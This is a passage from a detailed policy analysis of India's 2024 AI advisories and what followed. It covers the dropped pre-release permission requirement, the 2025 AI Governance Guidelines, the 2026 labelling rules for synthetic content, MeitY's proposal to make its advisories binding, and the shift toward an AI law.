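The ministers answered the legal objections by saying that the advisory was not binding. Vaishnaw said so on 4 March, according to Rediff's *AI Model Testing*, but also insisted that no untested model should reach the public. JSA agreed that advisories are not binding, citing "a plethora of judgments" without naming any. Yet the letter warned of prosecution and demanded immediate compliance and a report within 15 days. Chandrasekhar described its status by saying, "We are doing it as an advisory today asking you to comply with it."

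Companies therefore had to guess how far they could rely on the advisory being "not binding". A large platform with many other dealings with the government would hesitate to ignore the ministry. A startup that had never received the letter had less to fear, provided it could find out what the letter contained.

MeitY had not published the advisory, so journalists and lawyers worked from copies. Hasgeek's contributors did not know whether companies that had not received the advisory also had to submit a report, and they asked the ministry to extend the deadline and hold a public consultation. BTG Advaya doubted that MeitY could manage reports from every intermediary in a market as large as India's.

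The advisory reminded Sinha of the draft National Encryption Policy of 2015, which the government withdrew within a month and blamed on a junior officer. The ministers were less apologetic in March 2024. In his second post, Chandrasekhar blamed the confusion on people who he said ought to know better. Sinha also urged caution because 17 petitions against the IT Rules were already before the courts, so MeitY was extending rules that might be struck down.

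### The case for the first advisory

The government faced a real problem, because hundreds of millions of Indians were about to vote and generative tools had made convincing fakes easy to produce. Pahwa criticised the government's handling of Gemini but also warned that 2024 would be the election of deepfakes. GTRI's founder, Ajay Srivastava, thought the advisory was "in the right spirit" but needed major changes.

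An essay in the newsletter of the Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI), first posted on the author's personal blog on 5 April, called the first advisory timely. The author saw the advisory as an attempt to contain deepfakes, algorithmic bias and the premature release of models. The essay recommended that platforms report their internal test results for independent experts to evaluate. It did not defend the permission requirement, and it treated the requirement's removal as settling the most contentious issue.

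The danger from deepfakes is a better argument for labelling than for requiring permission. Someone who wants to fake a politician's speech can use a tool already in circulation, so delaying Google's next chatbot would not stop them. Requiring permission makes more sense as a response to companies that release a product to millions of people and then excuse its mistakes because it is new. Vaishnaw complained of this: "Some people have apologised that they didn't test the model properly before uploading it." CoinGeek reports that Google had apologised to the government for Gemini and called it "unreliable".

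The advisory's phrase "under-testing / unreliable" closely matches the excuse that Chandrasekhar rejected on 2 March, so the drafters may have meant only models whose own makers describe them as experimental. That rule would have been much narrower and easier to defend, because a company could have avoided it by finishing its tests. However, the text does not limit the phrase this way, and neither minister offered that definition when critics asked for one.

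### Reactions to the revised advisory

Most commentators welcomed the end of the permission requirement and attributed it to the backlash. In a May 2024 brief, ISAS, a research institute in Singapore, took a favourable view of the moves after the first advisory, seeing them as part of a broader policy of pursuing AI's economic benefits while guarding against its risks. The essay in CeRAI's newsletter criticised the "unfortunate back and forth" and cited it as a reason to consult people first.

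The essay's main complaint was that the revised advisory still left unclear whom it covered, how to comply and who would enforce it. Only eight services had reportedly received it, so the author argued that if MeitY meant to regulate only social media, it should have said so in the text. MeitY would then have had to explain why fairness duties should begin when a model reaches social media, since bias can enter earlier, during development.

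The author thought the ban on bias nearly impossible to obey without technical guidance, test data or safety benchmarks from the government. The new duty to identify whoever alters synthetic content seemed no easier to meet, especially once the file had left the platform. The author preferred measures to stop deepfakes from spreading widely, which do not depend on finding the culprit. The author praised the duty to warn users that unlawful content could lead to suspension or prosecution, because it is easy to carry out and might make people hesitate. Platforms already had that duty under the December advisory.

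JSA welcomed the revision but still could not identify a clear legal basis for it, and so questioned whether MeitY could enforce it. MeitY had also dropped the status report requirement, so it had no routine way to learn whether anyone had complied.

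## India's AI rules after the advisories

The permission requirement has not returned to India's rules since MeitY dropped it in March 2024. The revised advisory only recommended labelling, but the government added it to the binding IT Rules in February 2026. MeitY has also proposed a legal duty for intermediaries to follow its advisories, which would give future advisories the legal force that lawyers could not find in the first one. In mid-2026, the government began to argue that India probably needed an AI law, after long maintaining that it did not.

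### Divisions within the government

Before the first advisory, the government's position on AI legislation was less settled than its April 2023 statement suggested. It said then that it was not considering an AI law, but around the same time MeitY published a blueprint for the planned Digital India Act that included the regulation of "high-risk AI systems".

Mohanty and Sahu (2024), in *India's Advance on AI Regulation*, attribute such inconsistencies to disagreement among officials. Their study for the think tank Carnegie India draws on 17 anonymous interviews with senior officials, executives, lawyers, technologists and scholars, as well as documents and closed-door discussions. MeitY preferred a "light touch approach", but a member of the prime minister's economic advisory council had called for "proactive regulatory intervention", and an official who worked on AI policy complained that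 MeitY was "not doing enough" about the risks.

One official suggested that the first advisory came from another agency's influence, not from MeitY itself. If so, MeitY had never wanted the permission requirement and did not need critics to change its mind on 15 March. But this is a single anonymous remark, made after the advisory had become an embarrassment, and Mohanty and Sahu do not identify the agency. Chandrasekhar, a MeitY minister, also defended the requirement in public for several days and gave no sign that it was another agency's policy, though it may have been.

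### What the 2025 guidelines offer in place of approval

By November 2024 a subcommittee convened by MeitY had drafted a report on AI regulation but had not published it. In January 2025 the government published a draft report on AI governance guidelines, but this report created no duties of its own. In July MeitY appointed a new committee, which reviewed public feedback and wrote the *India AI Governance Guidelines*. MeitY released them on 5 November 2025.

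The committee adapted its seven principles from a report for India's central bank on AI in finance. "Innovation over Restraint" bears most directly on the permission requirement. It holds that, other things being equal, "responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint". The first advisory was a clear case of cautionary restraint, since it would have kept a model off the market until the government was satisfied with it. But because the principle applies only when other things are equal, it does not rule out requiring approval for an unusually dangerous system.

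In general the committee wanted India to regulate what people do with AI, through the existing regulators for each sector, and not the underlying technology. It concluded that existing law could deal with many of the risks and that India did not need a separate AI law "given the current assessment of risks". In place of approval it recommended several measures, most of which apply after release or depend on a company's own choice:

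- Companies would adopt voluntary codes, technical standards and self-certification. The government could reward them with public endorsement or technical help, and could later make some of the measures compulsory.
- A national database would collect reports of harm from AI. Companies could report their own incidents without fear of penalties.
- Liability would depend on what a company did in making or running the system, how much risk it could foresee, and how careful it had been.
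- Regulators would run "sandboxes", controlled settings in which companies could test new systems with some legal immunity, provided they published what they had tested and what risks they had found.
- Systems in sensitive sectors would need human oversight. Where a system acts too fast for a person to follow, as in automated trading, it would need automatic cut-outs instead.

The sandbox is the closest of these to the "insurance policy" that Chandrasekhar said the permission requirement was. It fits that description better than the requirement does, because a company that chose to join would receive actual immunity and the public would receive evidence in return.

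Under the guidelines, the Pune firm with the farming chatbot would no longer have to find an office to apply to. It would test the chatbot itself, perhaps certify the results, and give farmers a way to complain in their own language. If a wrong pesticide dose destroyed a crop, the firm's liability would depend partly on how well it had tested, but it would still not know how much testing was enough. Tripathy had complained in 2024 about the lack of a testing standard. The committee recommended common standards, shared test data and a single circular listing the laws that apply. These would help a great deal, but they were only proposals.

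The guidelines' chapters on regulation, risk and accountability do not mention the March 2024 advisories, but they deal with several of the same problems, including whether a chatbot counts as an intermediary. The committee thought that safe harbour would probably not protect many systems that generate or modify content, and recommended amending the IT Act to specify who is responsible for what. Narendran had made a similar argument during the Gemini controversy.

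### Towards an AI law

The government repeated its position on 19 December 2025, telling the upper house that India did not need a single AI law for all sectors at that stage, but it changed this position within a year.

The guidelines had proposed an AI Governance Group, a small permanent body to coordinate policy across ministries, and a committee of experts to advise it. They assigned technical safety work to the existing AI Safety Institute. In February 2026 the government's press office still listed the group and the expert committee as recommendations, in PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026). In late April, Aryan (2026) reported in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* on a "newly formed" Artificial Intelligence Governance and Economic Group, which appears to be the proposed group under a longer name. Aryan wrote that it planned to argue for one legal framework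 to cover all AI companies, among them the makers of chatbots and the language models behind them. Under the guidelines, the coordinating body was to study gaps in the law, but new legislation was among the long-term tasks.

Vaishnaw said in June that a new framework might be necessary because the IT Act predates modern AI. On 3 July Krishnan, MeitY's top civil servant, went a little further, saying that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation" (*Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary*, The Pioneer, 2026). Krishnan had written the foreword to the guidelines eight months earlier. His July statement is compatible with the guidelines, since the committee had based its advice on the risks at the time.

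On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month. The paper would focus on safety, and he singled out deepfakes as a danger, according to Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). Two weeks later he told a conference that AI's risks now justified a law. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) noted that he did not explain the change or describe any draft duties. The paper had still not appeared on 6 December, when Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry attributed the delay to advances in AI models.

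None of these statements proposed government approval before release, but some leave room for it. Vaishnaw urged the leading AI countries to agree on principles for evaluating the technology, and a government that evaluates models may eventually want to stop one that does badly. But he also wanted industry to take the main responsibility for AI's risks, which fits better with companies testing their own models. The consultation paper should show which approach MeitY prefers. If the paper proposes approval, MeitY will have to address the questions the first advisory left open, including who applies, to whom, and how long the government may take to answer.

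### Labelling becomes a legal duty

The revised advisory had asked intermediaries to label synthetic content or embed an identifier in it. On 22 October 2025 MeitY published draft amendments that would make this a condition of safe harbour. According to Nishith Desai Associates' *Proposed Rules for AI Generated Content Amid Deepfake Concerns*, intermediaries whose services create or alter synthetic content would have to mark it prominently, with a label covering at least 10% of the content, or embed permanent metadata. Significant social media intermediaries would also have to ask users whether their uploads were synthetic, check the answers with technical tools, and ensure that synthetic material was labelled.

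SFLC.in, an Indian digital rights group, objected in its *Comments on the Draft Amendments to the IT Rules, 2021* to the draft's definition of synthetic content. The definition covered anything generated or modified even partly by a computer, which could include harmless uses. A photograph with corrected brightness would arguably have needed a label. The group feared that platforms would censor too much.

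The government issued the final amendments in February 2026 with a narrower definition. According to The Pioneer, they cover audio and visual material that AI has created or altered and that appears real or authentic. They exclude routine editing, accessibility improvements, and good-faith educational or design work. The 10% minimum also seems to have been dropped. In July the government told Parliament that intermediaries must ensure "clear labelling and traceable metadata" for lawful AI-generated content, according to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026), which gives no minimum size.

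| | Revised advisory, March 2024 | Draft rules, October 2025 | Final rules, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Advice, of disputed force | Proposal | Binding condition of safe harbour |
| Content | Text, sound, images or video that could serve as misinformation or a deepfake | Anything a computer helped to generate or modify | Realistic audio and visual material, with exceptions |
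| Mark | Label or embedded identifier | Prominent label or permanent metadata, with a 10% minimum | Clear label and traceable metadata |

The final rules are legally stricter than the advisory but cover less. They do not seem to cover text, so the Pune firm could send farmers typed advice without a synthetic content label, although a lifelike voice on the telephone might need one. The advisory's other label, a warning that an unreliable model may be wrong, does not appear in these accounts of the rules. That warning is probably more useful to a farmer than the synthetic content label, since most people who consult a chatbot know they are talking to a machine.

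MeitY has continued to adjust the labelling duty. By July it had proposed that labels on visual material should stay visible for as long as the material is displayed. This would make it harder to remove a label by trimming the first few seconds of a video, but it would do little to stop someone from making a fake with a tool that adds no label.

The February amendments also require platforms to take down synthetic content within three hours when a court or competent authority flags it. Outlook India's *Centre Cuts Sensitive Content Takedown Window To 2 Hours* (2026) reported in August that the limit was two hours for sensitive content and three for unlawful posts after a valid direction. In November 2023 MeitY had allowed 36 hours for misinformation and deepfakes. The case for a shorter limit is strong because a fake video can reach millions of people in 36 hours. But three hours leaves little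 time to check whether an order is lawful, and a platform that risks losing safe harbour will usually delete the content before checking.

It remains in dispute whether the rules apply to the makers of AI models. SFLC.in argued that a service that composes content from a user's prompt is not an intermediary, because it does more than host or transmit that content, and that only an amendment to the IT Act could make it one. In the July reply, the government would not commit itself, saying that the answer "depends upon the nature of the service provided" and the functions it performs. That may be correct, but it does not tell chatbot makers whether the rules apply to them, which companies were already asking in March 2024.

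### From advice to obligation

MeitY had not consulted on a draft of the first advisory, but it published a draft of the synthetic content rules and took comments until 6 November 2025. The definition then changed in the direction SFLC.in had wanted, though this does not prove that its comments caused the change. The comment period lasted only 15 days, but it let companies read the proposal and object before the rules bound them.

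In March 2026, MeitY proposed strengthening its advisories, the instrument it had used in 2024. The draft amendment, published in *Inviting feedback comments of stakeholders* (2026), would add a sub-rule requiring intermediaries to "comply with and give effect to" the ministry's advisories, orders, guidelines, codes of practice and other instructions. The sub-rule would join the due diligence duties in Rule 3, so an intermediary that ignored an advisory could lose its safe harbour.

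MeitY called the amendments "clarificatory and procedural in nature" and said they were intended to improve legal certainty, according to ThePrint. This rule would make clear that companies could not ignore an advisory, whereas in 2024 they had to guess whether they could. But turning advice into an obligation is a substantive change. Vaishnaw had defended the first advisory by pointing out that it was not binding, and that defence would no longer be available.

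SFLC.in raised two objections to the proposal. The government must lay rules made under the IT Act before Parliament for 30 days, but a ministry can issue an advisory without showing it to Parliament. The draft also includes no duty of transparency. These objections are serious given what happened in March 2024, when MeitY sent its letter to a few companies and everybody else relied on unofficial copies. Under the proposed rule, such a letter could have immediately made government permission a condition of safe harbour. A company could still have asked a court to decide whether the ministry had exceeded its powers under the IT Act, but while it waited, it would have had to risk its legal protection or keep its product off the market.

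MeitY accepted comments in the consultation until 14 April but promised not to disclose them to anyone "at any stage". Confidentiality may encourage companies to speak frankly about a ministry that regulates them, but it also prevents outsiders from checking how much opposition the proposal met, except where a group publishes its own submission, as SFLC.in did.

In August an official said that MeitY might bring the rule on advisories into force separately from the rest of the package, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). It is unclear whether the ministry has done so, but it continues to issue advisories. Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) reported on 2 December that a new one calls on platforms to share government takedown notices with the users they affect, and to explain the action and the alleged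 violation. The advisory does not apply to blocking orders under section 69A of the IT Act. The request is sensible and makes government censorship easier to challenge, but its legal force depends on what happens to the March proposal.

### How much the backlash changed

MeitY very probably dropped the permission requirement because of the backlash. It did so after two weeks of intense criticism, and no other event in those weeks explains the decision as well. The official's remark to Mohanty and Sahu is consistent with this, because if another agency had pressed for the advisory, public anger would have given MeitY a good reason to resist.

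The 2025 guidelines are much harder to attribute to the backlash. Their rejection of a separate AI law matches what the government told Parliament in April 2023, almost a year before the first advisory, so they may only mark a return to the earlier position. The government also had other reasons to avoid strict rules. In March 2024 it launched the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme of about $1.3 billion to support computing, data and Indian models. None of the industry representatives whom Mohanty and Sahu interviewed wanted a standalone AI law. The guidelines would probably have looked similar if MeitY had never sent the March letter.

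The 2024 criticism is somewhat more likely to have influenced the move to published drafts, because secrecy and the lack of consultation were among the main complaints. But MeitY had already held two rounds of talks with platforms about deepfakes in November 2023, before the advisory. In 2026 it also proposed making its advisories compulsory without requiring itself to publish them. The ministry may have learned from the lawyers who found no legal basis for the first advisory that it needed stronger legal authority.

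### The Dialogue and the later documents

It is unclear whether The Dialogue took a public position on the guidelines, the synthetic content rules or the proposal on advisories. MeitY promised to keep submissions on the advisories proposal confidential, so any from The Dialogue would be public only if the think tank released it.

The guidelines resemble The Dialogue's 2023 paper in places. Both divide responsibility among developers, deployers and the people who use a system, and both rely heavily on companies to apply principles themselves. But this is weak evidence of influence, because the committee could easily have taken the idea of dividing responsibility from elsewhere. Mohanty and Sahu described separate duties for developers and deployers as the usual approach, and the European Union had already put them into its AI Act.

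Sahiba's complaint about missing procedures and timelines applies more directly to the March 2026 proposal. In 2024 a company could hope that an unclear instruction was only advice. Under the proposed rule it would have to obey the instruction, and the ministry could still leave out procedures and timelines.
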